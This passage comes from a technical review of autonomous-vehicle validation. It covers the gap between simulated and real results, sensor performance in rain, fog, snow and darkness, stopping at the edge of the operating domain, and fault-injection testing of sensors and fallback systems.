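| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

If a developer adjusts a simulator until its rain of 50 millimetres an hour affects the lidar as the 50-millimetre setting at the CARISSMA test facility does, the simulated rain will have the effect of about 31 millimetres an hour. The car will then appear to perform better in heavy rain than it does.

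Artificial rain can match the intensity of real rain and still affect lidar differently. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which heavier artificial rain reduced the number of lidar points returned from a target, as expected, until the number partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. A lidar model fitted to those data would wrongly predict more returned points at that intensity than in somewhat lighter rain.

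Xia and colleagues measured the size and speed of drops at 45 points in a patch of artificial rain 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They compared these measurements with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and used 728 samples of lidar data from real rain to check whether the sensor responded in the same way. The rain varied across the patch even at a single setting. The two paths they recommend for testing were equivalent to real rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres an hour, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Testers should therefore report the rain along the sensor's path rather than the setting on the machine. The patch is also too short to show how the effect of rain builds up over longer distances. A car that has to detect a pedestrian 50 metres away must do so through 50 metres of rain.

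### From sensor errors to wrong verdicts

A simulator's vehicle physics can be wrong by a large factor. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a manoeuvre that reverses a car's heading in simulation and in a real vehicle. The simulated runs reached 10.4 times the friction limit, about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, yet the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. The simulated car also rotated at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at 40, but most of that difference was due to speed, so it isn't a fair measure of the simulator's error. A simulator can get forces and body roll wrong in extreme manoeuvres and still be accurate in gentle driving, so the EU's search for unrealistic behaviour has to include extreme inputs.

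*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested whether more realistic images make a simulated car behave more like a real one. It compared the same end-to-end driving system in the real world, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with camera images reconstructed from real scenes, with three runs in each setting. The car's path was closer to its real-world path with the reconstructed images than in the ordinary simulator. This is promising, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often simulated and real tests would give the same pass or fail result.

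Experimenters can look for the cause of a difference between simulated and real results by replacing one simulated part at a time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real-world tests. Each setting except software-in-the-loop yielded 800 camera images and 800 lidar point clouds. Some runs used the true positions of obstacles, and others used the positions the perception software detected. If the car goes wrong only with detected positions, perception is the likely cause.

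Most research stops short of the pass/fail verdict. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Better images may make no difference to the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run the same tests in simulation and reality and publish all four combinations of results. An invented example of 200 paired tests shows why:

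| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 4 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 6 |

The simulator's result matches the real one in 93% of the tests, but the simulator misses four of the ten real failures. If it detects only 60% of all failures, the developer needs 50,000 clean tests for the rainy crossing instead of 30,000. Because the 60% figure comes from only ten real failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 26%, and the developer would then need about 115,000 tests.

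Repeating a simulation reduces only chance variation, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. It cannot correct a systematic error, such as leaving out spray from other vehicles.

### The generative simulators of 2026

Building a virtual street by hand is slow, and the result often looks artificial. Developers now use two kinds of learned simulator instead. One reconstructs places that a car has driven through, and the other can also generate places and events that no car has recorded.

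AlpaSim mainly uses reconstruction. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* explains that the company's NuRec software converts driving logs into 3D Gaussian splats, many small, soft-edged blobs that together represent a scene. A computer can draw the scene from new viewpoints as the car moves. AlpaSim combines these images with simulated vehicle motion and traffic. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reports that more than 900 reconstructed scenarios are available and that users can plug in their own driving software, renderers and data.

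The simulated images become less reliable as the car departs from the recorded path. If it brakes, its cameras mostly show the same street a little later, but if it swerves into the next lane, the simulator may have to draw the side of a parked van that no camera recorded. *AETHER* (2026) notes that existing methods can repair such views with generative models, but only in camera images and without measuring the remaining error. It proposes a "trust region" calibrated on perception, similar to the envelope in EU law.

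NVIDIA has shown that AlpaSim works as a shared research tool, and competitors such as *Lao Siji* have used it to compare driving software. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents the toolchain as a way to validate driving software across "millions of virtual scenarios", with other NVIDIA models supplying new weather, lighting and edge cases. But the company's March announcement says AlpaSim is designed for research and development, and gives no figures on how well simulated results match results on the road. A high score in AlpaSim can therefore help choose between two versions of the software, but does not by itself show that either is safe. NVIDIA is also moving towards generated worlds. *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams* (Rubloff, 2026) describes AlpaDreams as a research preview that takes the company's Cosmos world model towards closed-loop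 simulation.

Waymo already uses a world model of this kind. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can control a simulation by changing how the car drives, by rearranging the road, signals and other road users, or by describing the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

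Waymo's published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus and a street of palm trees covered in snow. They show that the model can generate very varied scenes for both camera and lidar, and that engineers can direct it. Waymo also claims that the model stays realistic when the car takes a new route, where pure reconstruction fails, and that it provides a more rigorous safety benchmark. It has published clips supporting the first claim, but no measurements of accuracy for either. Lambertenghi and colleagues name four things to evaluate in such a simulator: new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. If the sensors disagree, for example because the generated camera image shows the elephant 30 metres away and the lidar data put it at 35 metres, the car may fail because of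 a conflict that would never occur on the road.

### Whether a model can invent a rare event correctly

A model trained on ordinary driving may generate a rare event that looks realistic but is inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues warn about physically impossible movements in generated scenarios, and their warning applies here too.

The simulation of snow on a street with palm trees can be wrong in several ways. The model has to produce the right reflections from falling snow in the lidar data, and the simulated drivers have to behave like people who aren't used to snow. Another part of the simulator has to make the tyres slip by the right amount. An engineer watching the clip can judge whether the street looks snowy, but not whether the lidar data, the drivers' behaviour or the tyre slip is correct.

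Waymo replies that its model learned from more than driving data. Genie 3, the model it is built on, was trained on an extremely large and diverse set of videos, so it has information about events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Later training transfers this information to lidar. Waymo contrasts this approach with simulators trained from scratch on a company's own road data. It also says that simulations converted from dashcam videos are the most realistic, because they start from real footage.

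A model trained on many videos of floods should generate more realistic images of a flood than one trained only on videos of dry streets. This training gives less reason to trust its lidar data, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data and the model has to infer how a laser would reflect from floodwater or an elephant. The same limitation applies when a model converts dashcam footage into a simulation. The camera images are based on a real event, but the model still generates the lidar data and everything the sensors detect once the car leaves the original path.

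Waymo could test its reply by taking rare events that its cars have recorded with both cameras and lidar, keeping them out of the training data, generating the lidar data from the camera images alone, and comparing the result with the recording. It would be more important to check whether the driving software makes the same decisions with the generated data as with the recorded data. Until a developer publishes results of this kind, generated events are much better for finding failures than for showing that a car is safe. If a car drives into simulated floodwater, engineers can investigate and stage a similar event on a track. But a car that stops correctly a thousand times may only have learned to handle floods as the model generates them, which could differ from real ones.

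## Testing in darkness, glare, rain, fog and snow

Engineers can check simulated weather only against measurements of real weather. They need to know how real weather affects each sensor, the tyres' grip and the way other people drive and walk.

### What each condition does

A camera records light from the scene, lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. They have different weaknesses:

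| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Road and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Too little light; long exposures blur the image | Supplies its own light | Unaffected | Drivers notice pedestrians late |
| Glare | Low sun or headlights wash out part of the image | Sunlight adds a little noise | Unaffected | Dazzled drivers miss signals and people |
| Rain | Drops on the lens; reflections from the road | Weaker returns; puddles deflect the pulses | False detections from nearby drops | Longer braking; people hurry under hoods and umbrellas |
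| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Weaker returns; false ones close to the sensor | Almost unaffected | Fewer people out; drivers see each other late |
| Snow | Flakes and covered lenses block the view; lane markings vanish | False returns from flakes | Fairly robust, unless snow covers it | Very long braking; people walk in the road |

Fog weakens lidar signals more than radar signals because lidar uses much shorter wavelengths. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception in fog, gives the size of fog droplets as roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, about a hundred times the size of the largest droplets, so fog hardly weakens its signal. Lidar wavelengths, at 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, are close to the size of the smaller droplets, which scatter the light strongly. Rain disturbs radar more than fog does because raindrops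 are often a millimetre or more across.

For cameras, *FogDrive* uses a standard formula for the light that reaches each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the light from the object, A the light from the fog itself, d the distance and β a measure of the fog's density. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose the woman in the dark coat is 50 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility. Then t is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the pixels that should show her record 22% of her light plus 78% of the fog's light, A. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, only 22% × 22%, or 5%, of the usual signal returns. Light from headlights also crosses the fog twice at night, and it lights up the fog in front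 of the camera.

In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) compared the three sensors in an indoor hall at CARISSMA, the German test centre. A white SUV drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away in dry air, in fog with about 8 metres of visibility, and in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres an hour. They ran the tests in light and in darkness.

- The lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Droplets around the sensor reflected many of the pulses before they could reach the road.
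- The radar detected the SUV in every condition, with the fewest points in heavy rain. It also detected the rain itself, out to about 5 metres at the lower intensity and 11 metres at the higher one.
- The camera's detection software was much less confident in fog until the SUV was close. In the dark, it often missed the SUV altogether, although nearly half of its training data came from night driving.

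The software was a general-purpose detector, and a commercial driving system should do better, so the differences between sensors are more informative than the absolute results. *K-Radar* (2022), which used data recorded on real roads, also found radar more robust than lidar in sleet and snow. But radar provides "only coarse geometric information" (*ObsDriveBench*, 2026), so it may detect something 50 metres ahead without showing whether it is a person or a signpost.

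Poor grip makes a late detection more dangerous. Assume the same half-second delay as before and illustrative braking rates of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, 5 on a wet one, 2 on snow and 1 on ice. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then stops in 39 metres on the dry road, 50 on the wet one, 110 on snow and 210 on ice. If falling snow also cuts the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian from 50 metres to 30, it can stop in time only from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) or less, which is half the speed it could manage on the wet road with detection at 50 metres.

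### Making bad weather, or waiting for it

In a fog or rain chamber, testers can repeat the same conditions on the same day, which is almost impossible outdoors. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), which tested radar and lidar on a dummy at CARISSMA, treats this repeatability as more important than any difference between artificial and natural weather. Even so, visibility in the fog was nominally 20 metres but varied between 17 and 23. Studies also label rain intensity differently. This paper classes 16 millimetres an hour as heavy, while Sezgin and colleagues call it light.

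Space is a more serious limitation. CARISSMA's indoor rain covers an area of 50 by 4 metres, and the SUV in the hall drove at no more than 20 km/h. Engineers can use such a test to compare sensors, but not to find out what happens when a car enters a fog bank at motorway speed.

Test tracks with sprayed rain can provide more room, but the rain may be unrealistic. Xia and colleagues measured one "drizzle" setting along different paths a car could take within a single lane, and the average rainfall ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour depending on the path. In real rain, larger drops fall faster. The artificial rain had too many small, slow drops, perhaps because the spray broke larger ones apart. Even the two paths they recommend scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for how closely their drops resembled real rain, where 1 would be an exact match.

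For a given rainfall rate, small, slow drops put more reflecting surface in the air, so they may disturb lidar more than real rain would. If a facility delivers less rain than its setting indicates, this causes an error in the opposite direction, but testers can't assume the two errors cancel out. The real rain that Xia and colleagues used for comparison reached only 20 millimetres an hour, while some facilities test at about 100.

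At night, testers can pull a dummy across an unlit track and vary its clothing, the headlights and the approach speed. This is the safest way to stage an encounter with a pedestrian in a dark coat, but it simplifies the encounter. A dummy on a rail doesn't hesitate or turn back, and a dry track doesn't reflect oncoming headlights as a wet street does. Passing the test with one coat on a dry track is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle would pass with a darker coat in the rain.

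Seasonal road campaigns provide real weather, real traffic and real dirt on the sensors, but nobody can schedule or repeat the weather, and its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changes. For example, Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two sets of recordings from snowy roads. The first set had 4,100 frames from Michigan's Upper Peninsula with 30,104 labelled cars, and the detectors had been trained only on clear weather. The second had 7,000 frames from Canada, and the researchers used half of them for further training.

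On both sets, the detectors scored better as the snow got heavier. When Yang and Bos removed the snowflakes from the Michigan data, the scores rose by 6.72% on average, so falling snow did interfere. But the cars in heavy snow returned more lidar points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the cars made them larger and caused their shiny surfaces to reflect light in all directions. They have not yet confirmed this, but their warning about sorting results into broad classes such as "light snow" and "heavy snow" doesn't depend on it. A developer who compared only the averages could conclude that heavy snow is safe. The labels included only cars, so the results don't show how well the detectors find pedestrians in snow.

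Yang and Bos also cite an earlier estimate that heavy snow reduces vehicle detection by up to 50%. That estimate combined recordings from different lidars, so some of the loss may have come from the sensors rather than the snow. A better comparison would use the same sensors and routes in every condition. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) comes closer, with one car and five cameras. Its dataset covers four kinds of route in each of six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light), plus one route in good light, for 25 combinations. The dataset is small, but it includes glare, which the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists among the conditions that few datasets document.

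### Adding fog to a clear day

Developers can also add weather to existing recordings. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to 270,000 training images from Waymo's public dataset. Their program estimates the distance to everything in an image and applies the fog formula to each pixel. For lidar, the program calculates the weakened return from the object and the false return from the fog, and keeps whichever is stronger. It uses the same visibility setting for both sensors, so the camera and lidar data show the same fog.

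Detectors trained on 75% of the images, with a mixture of fog densities, did about as well as detectors trained on all of them with a single density. In a later experiment that is more relevant to testing, Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With the standard training settings, these detectors did worse on real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times as high, they did better, but by at most 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet people had preferred the synthetic images to those from an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Fog that looks convincing to people can evidently still make a detector worse on real fog, and a test that relies on it could also give wrong results.

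Adding synthetic fog to a recording from a clear day also leaves the traffic unchanged. Mohamed and Huang point out that real fog keeps people at home, but the recording still has the crowds of a clear day, moving as people do when they can see each other.

Simulators often add weather to only some of the sensors. According to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), bad weather in the CARLA simulator mainly affects the cameras and leaves lidar and radar ideal. The paper itself adds fog and rain to the lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because a poor model might introduce errors of its own. *FogDrive* also leaves radar unchanged in fog. This is reasonable for fog but less realistic for heavy rain, in which Sezgin and colleagues found false radar detections out to 11 metres. Any comparison of sensors on such data therefore favours radar.

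### Finding the difficult conditions

Testers could spend years on combinations of rain, light and clothing that cause no trouble. In a doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund, Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, developed a way to find the troublesome ones and turn them into tests of the whole driving system. She worked with Volkswagen and designed the method to fit ISO 21448 and the EU regulation. It sorts difficult conditions into three types, illustrated here with the rainy crossing:

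- The presence or absence of something, such as missing street lights.
- The behaviour of something, such as a pedestrian who stops halfway across.
- An interaction, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road and hiding her.

Each type has a fixed, machine-readable form, so engineers can trace a condition from its discovery to a test result. To find the conditions, experts first model a driving scenario, then work out which manoeuvres by the car would be dangerous in it, and then ask what in the surroundings could cause those manoeuvres. For example, if the dangerous manoeuvre is failing to brake, they look for anything that could hide a pedestrian or make one look like something else. Starting from the manoeuvre should help them avoid just listing bad weather.

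Zhu's second source is test drives in which a human took over from the automated system. A program reconstructs these events from the car's lists of detected objects, correcting positions and trying to remove false objects and restore missing ones. These reconstructions can reveal conditions the experts overlooked. But a pedestrian the software never detected is missing from the data, as with the labelling tool of Yildiz and colleagues.

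In the last step, engineers check that the condition is compatible with an existing scenario. They can't add low sun to a midnight drive, for example. They then insert the condition, vary its parameters and run the tests. Zhu demonstrated this step in simulation.

### Stopping at the edge of the ODD

Excluding a condition from the ODD improves safety only if the car, or someone watching over it, notices the condition in time. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, and road and lane markings among the conditions that a driverless car must recognise. The car must also anticipate leaving its ODD. At the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

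The manufacturer sets the boundary itself and chooses how to express it. A limit such as "rain up to 10 millimetres an hour" is easy for an authority to understand, but a car doesn't usually carry a rain gauge, and the same rate can affect its sensors differently depending on the size of the drops. "Able to detect an adult at 50 metres" is closer to what safety requires, but the car can't check that directly on an empty road.

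Sudden fog is a hard case for this rule. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second enters a fog bank that cuts its view to 30 metres, and there is a broken-down van in the fog. Even with hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 43 metres to stop, so it hits the van at about 46 km/h. To stop before the fog bank with the gentler braking of an MRM, the car has to detect the fog from 60 metres away. If it detects the fog only after entering and takes two seconds to confirm it, it travels another 40 metres in that time.

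The car has to detect a loss of visibility using the same sensors that are affected by it. Software that only lists the objects it detects can produce the same empty list for an empty road and a hidden one. The car therefore needs positive evidence that its sensors can still see the road. It can check whether the lidar still receives returns from the road surface, or whether the cameras still show the signs and kerbs on its map. It can also compare sensors. If the radar is tracking a car 60 metres ahead and the camera shows nothing, the camera's view is probably blocked or degraded.

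Sezgin and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. It rates each sensor's performance as good, moderate or poor, using signs such as image sharpness, the density of lidar points and the distance to the nearest return. For lidar and radar, it gives a separate rating for every 2 metres of distance. Choosing the signs is difficult. In their hall, bright, foggy images had the highest overall contrast, so a monitor that treated low contrast as the sign of fog would have been wrong. Their fog was also unusually easy to recognise because it was so thick. With 8 metres of visibility, an object 20 metres away keeps less than 0.1% of its contrast. With 100 metres of visibility, it keeps 55%, but the fog is still dangerous at high speed.

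A monitor can also be too sensitive. Rain alone removed more than 40% of the lidar's ground points in the hall, so a car that stopped whenever it lost 40% would stop in many ordinary showers. Stopping in fog is also dangerous, since the driver behind may see only 30 metres too. It may be safer to include moderate fog in the ODD at a lower speed. At 49 km/h, the car could stop within 30 metres using the gentle braking of an MRM. The regulation allows a car to respond to bad weather by temporarily reducing its speed. The manufacturer could then reserve the full stop for fog too thick to drive in at any useful speed.

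### How Waymo prepares for winter

An operator can also keep its cars away from bad weather. Waymo described its approach to snow in October 2025, when it already operated in rain and fog. It first drove in snowy regions to learn how conditions vary, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to ice, and then adapted its common driving system to them. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car reduces its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor traction. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

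In the third step, Waymo tests the system on roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Finally, it opens the service with rules about which local conditions the cars may operate in. The cars also measure the weather and share the data, so a car that enters a fog bank could in principle warn the ones behind it.

Waymo followed this sequence in Denver. Metzger (2026), in *No-mo drivers*, reported in July that driverless rides were weeks away, ten months after Waymo had launched in the city, so the company had been there for a full winter before it opened to the public. On 1 September it began offering rides to selected users and planned to add others gradually, according to Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. Opening in late summer gave Waymo some time to run the service before the first snow, but the opening did not test driverless service in winter.

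Waymo's account describes a sensible plan but gives no evidence that the plan works. It omits how much snow or ice would stop the service, how often the cars misjudge traction, and what results a city must achieve before it opens. A storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 showed why those limits matter. Several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo suspended the service that day because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

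Five days later, with more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, Waymo paused the service in advance (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing based on a forecast is a useful second safeguard because it doesn't depend on each car recognising the danger. However, passengers lose their rides even if the storm misses the city, and the pause does little about fog that isn't forecast.

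### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Supporters of using only cameras argue that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for it. Cameras are also cheap and record details, such as the colour of a signal, that lidar and radar can't. When different kinds of sensor disagree, the software has to select which one to use, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or a needless stop.

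Some of the weather evidence supports them. Lidar doesn't help much in fog because its pulses have to cross the fog twice, and in the CARISSMA hall fog was the worst condition for both lidar and camera. Radar's picture is too coarse to replace a camera's. Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco even though they had three kinds of sensor.

The evidence for using several types of sensor is stronger in darkness and when something blocks the lens. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so an unlit road is much less of a problem for them. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences in the K-Radar dataset by how much the camera could see. In 9 of them, snow, rain or fog hid every object in the image, and in another 28 part of the image was blocked. K-Radar deliberately includes a lot of bad weather, so these shares don't show how often a camera is blinded in ordinary driving. Better image software can't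 solve the problem when every object is hidden. Lidar and radar may be degraded in the same sequences, but radar in particular often still works. American regulators have also investigated Tesla crashes in reduced visibility.

A supporter of cameras can reply that a car doesn't have to see through fog, because it can slow down or stop, as a careful person would. This argument is sound if the car reliably notices when it can't see and its operator accepts a narrower ODD. A second kind of sensor is especially helpful for noticing this, because the car can compare its readings with the camera's. The comparison with a careful person is also less reassuring than it seems, since people often drive too fast for the distance they can see.

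Testing the best camera-only system and the best multi-sensor system on the same roads, in the same rain, fog and darkness, would be fairer than switching off the lidar and radar on a Waymo car. Waymo's developers designed the software to use cameras, lidar and radar together, so its performance with cameras alone wouldn't settle the dispute over camera-only driving. The fairer test would record how far away each system detects a pedestrian, how quickly it detects that it can't see far enough ahead for its speed, and how often it stops unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops matter because a car that stopped whenever rain began would do very well on the other two measures.

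## Testing sensor failure and the fallback to a safe stop

A second kind of sensor also helps when the first one breaks, as long as the system notices the fault and can still drive, or at least stop, with the sensors that still work. Parts rarely break during test drives, so testers cause the faults themselves.

### Loud and silent failures

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, use three terms from ISO 26262. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a loose lidar bracket. It may produce an error, meaning a wrong value, such as a pedestrian's position that is off by a metre. The error may lead to a failure, in which the system stops doing its job and does not brake. They sort sensor faults by origin, but for a tester it matters just as much how a fault shows itself:

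| Kind | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure | A camera sends no images | Expected data do not arrive |
| Partial degradation | Dirt or ice on a lens; a lidar knocked out of line | Weaker signals, or disagreement with other sensors |
| Wrong but plausible reading | A camera keeps sending the same image | Only a comparison with something else |
| Loss of computing, power, positioning or connection | A processor resets; the car's estimated position jumps by a lane | Missed deadlines, low voltage or a mismatch with the map |

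A total sensor failure is fairly easy to test because the tester can unplug the camera and see whether the car reacts. Silent faults are harder to test because the data still look normal. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears 0.9 metres to one side, which may place her on the pavement instead of in the lane. Testers have to choose which angles and directions to try, many of which are harmless, and they need an independent record of where the pedestrian really was. The effect of a fault also depends on when it happens. A frozen camera image hardly differs from a live one while the car waits at a red light, but at 20 metres per second the car moves 10 metres in the half second after the image freezes.

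Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines several sensors may compensate for a faulty one without identifying it. The car then passes the test without anyone noticing that it has lost a backup sensor. They also found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain far fewer examples of faults inside the sensors.

### Choosing the faults

Engineers have three common methods for deciding which faults to test:

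- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail and work out what each would do to the car. This gives them a list of single faults to inject.
- In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and work back to the faults that could cause it. The tree shows which combinations to inject together.
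- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous if they were missing, wrong or badly timed, and ask how each could come about. This can suggest tests in which no part breaks, such as a remote worker approving a manoeuvre on the basis of old video.

The European Commission names all three as examples and requires manufacturers to work both from components up to hazards and from hazards down to the design.

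### Injecting a fault

Suppose the tester wants to know what happens if the front camera freezes as the car approaches the woman on the wet, unlit road. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 50 metres to stop.

1. The tester runs the scenario without a fault. If the car hits her anyway, the camera is not to blame.
2. The tester chooses the fault, its severity, when it starts and how long it lasts. Here the image freezes when she is 60 metres away.
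3. The tester injects it by altering the sensor data or by interfering with the hardware.
4. The tester records when the system detects that something is wrong, when it identifies the camera as the cause, and when it responds, for example by relying on lidar and radar.
5. The tester compares the total with the time available, and repeats the run with other starting moments.

If the image freezes when the car is 60 metres from the person in its path, the car has 10 metres, or half a second, before it must brake to stop in time. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, diagnosis 0.1 and the switch to other sensors 0.2, the car travels 12 metres before braking and reaches her at about 16 km/h. If the image freezes at 80 metres, the same response stops the car 18 metres short. A single run with the fault at a convenient moment is therefore weak evidence that the fallback works. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time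 Fault Injection* (2025) gives an example from a simulated engine controller, in which a delayed accelerator pedal signal did no harm during the first 120 seconds of a run but caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 seconds.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests also cover faults in the car's computer. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a set-up in which testers delay sensor data, alter the sensor mounting positions and angles that the software uses, and flip individual bits in the processors. A flipped bit may crash a program, or it may change a distance from 50 metres to 58, which is harder to notice.

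Testing single faults thoroughly is practical in simulation. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, each with four levels of severity. Testing every routine at each severity and 25 starting times would take 9,400 runs per scenario, or about five minutes on 1,000 simulators if each run takes 30 seconds. Testing every pair of different routines, with both faults starting together, would take about 1.7 million runs and 15 hours per scenario, so developers with thousands of scenarios need a fault tree to choose which pairs to test.

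Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on recorded data. Such data can be used to test whether a monitor detects a fault, but the stop itself has to be tested in a closed loop. The monitor also has to be tested on many runs without a fault to measure how often it raises false alarms. Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours would cause ten unnecessary stops a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

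### What happened when researchers broke Apollo's sensors

The most informative published results come from Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They injected 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault into Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator, with 100 scenarios for each fault. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most harmful settings found so far, looked for versions of the fault that made the car misbehave. They counted only scenarios that the car had driven correctly without the fault. These are some of their averages over ten rounds:

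| Fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |
| Camera tilted | 0.6 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10.2 |
| Camera lens partly covered | 25.8 |
| Camera lens broken | 34.2 |
| Lidar loses some of its beams | 60.8 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 85.8 |
| Lidar tilted | 95.0 |

The numbers count violations, which include speeding, running a red light, blocking someone and failing to arrive as well as collisions, and the algorithm was looking for the worst settings, so they aren't crash rates. The difference between the sensors is still striking. The lidar, which gave Apollo its distances, could correct for a tilted camera, but the camera could not do the same for a tilted lidar, so a car with two kinds of sensor does not necessarily have a backup for each.

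The lidar also could not compensate for some camera faults. When a colour fault gave the image a yellowish tint, Apollo misidentified a yellow traffic light as green and drove through. The image was otherwise sharp and complete, and lidar cannot check a signal's colour.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real car running Apollo. They stuck paper over the camera lens, tilted the lidar and shone a powerful torch at both sensors, using cardboard boxes in place of people and vehicles. On average, the violation recurred in 60% of cases with the covered lens, 82% with the tilted lidar and 92% with the strong light. This is good evidence that the problems were not just products of the simulator. But the team repeated only cases that had failed in simulation, so they could not discover sensor faults that the simulated car handled but a real car would not.

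### Redundancy and its limit

Suppose a car has two computers, either of which can bring it to a stop, and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing during a trip. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. The probability becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶

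which is a hundred times as high. A third computer of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it as well. Reducing the shared part from 1% to 0.1% would bring the probability down to about 10⁻⁷.

The 1% is illustrative, and a developer can't easily measure the true share. Confirming a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁶ by testing would take about three million trips without a joint failure. Engineers therefore look for anything the two channels have in common, such as a power supply, a cooling fan or a piece of software, and inject a fault there.

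Strong light from outside the car can degrade several sensors at once. Tian and colleagues mostly injected one fault at a time because they considered simultaneous faults rare, but they combined faults that arise from the same conditions. When light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar together, violations became significantly more frequent, because neither sensor could make up for what the other had lost. The light would not have affected radar, which Tian and colleagues did not test. The European Commission accordingly lists using different types of system for the same function as a possible safeguard, alongside a separate backup. Both options also appear in an amendment to the UN text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

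### What the European Union requires

Under the 2022 regulation, the automated driving system must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole dynamic driving task. If it can't, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) that allows for any loss of braking or steering. It should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest possible place, as it should at the edge of its operational design domain. It may brake harder if the failure is severe.

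The approval authority must check how the car reacts to a fault in any individual unit, meaning the smallest part that the manufacturer analyzes or replaces as a single item. Testers apply signals that imitate an internal failure and compare the car's reaction with the manufacturer's hazard analysis. The requirement is strong because the manufacturer cannot know in advance which unit the authority will choose. But the regulation does not specify which failure to imitate. Testers could simulate a lidar that has failed completely or one that is misaligned by a degree, and the complete failure is a much easier test for the car.

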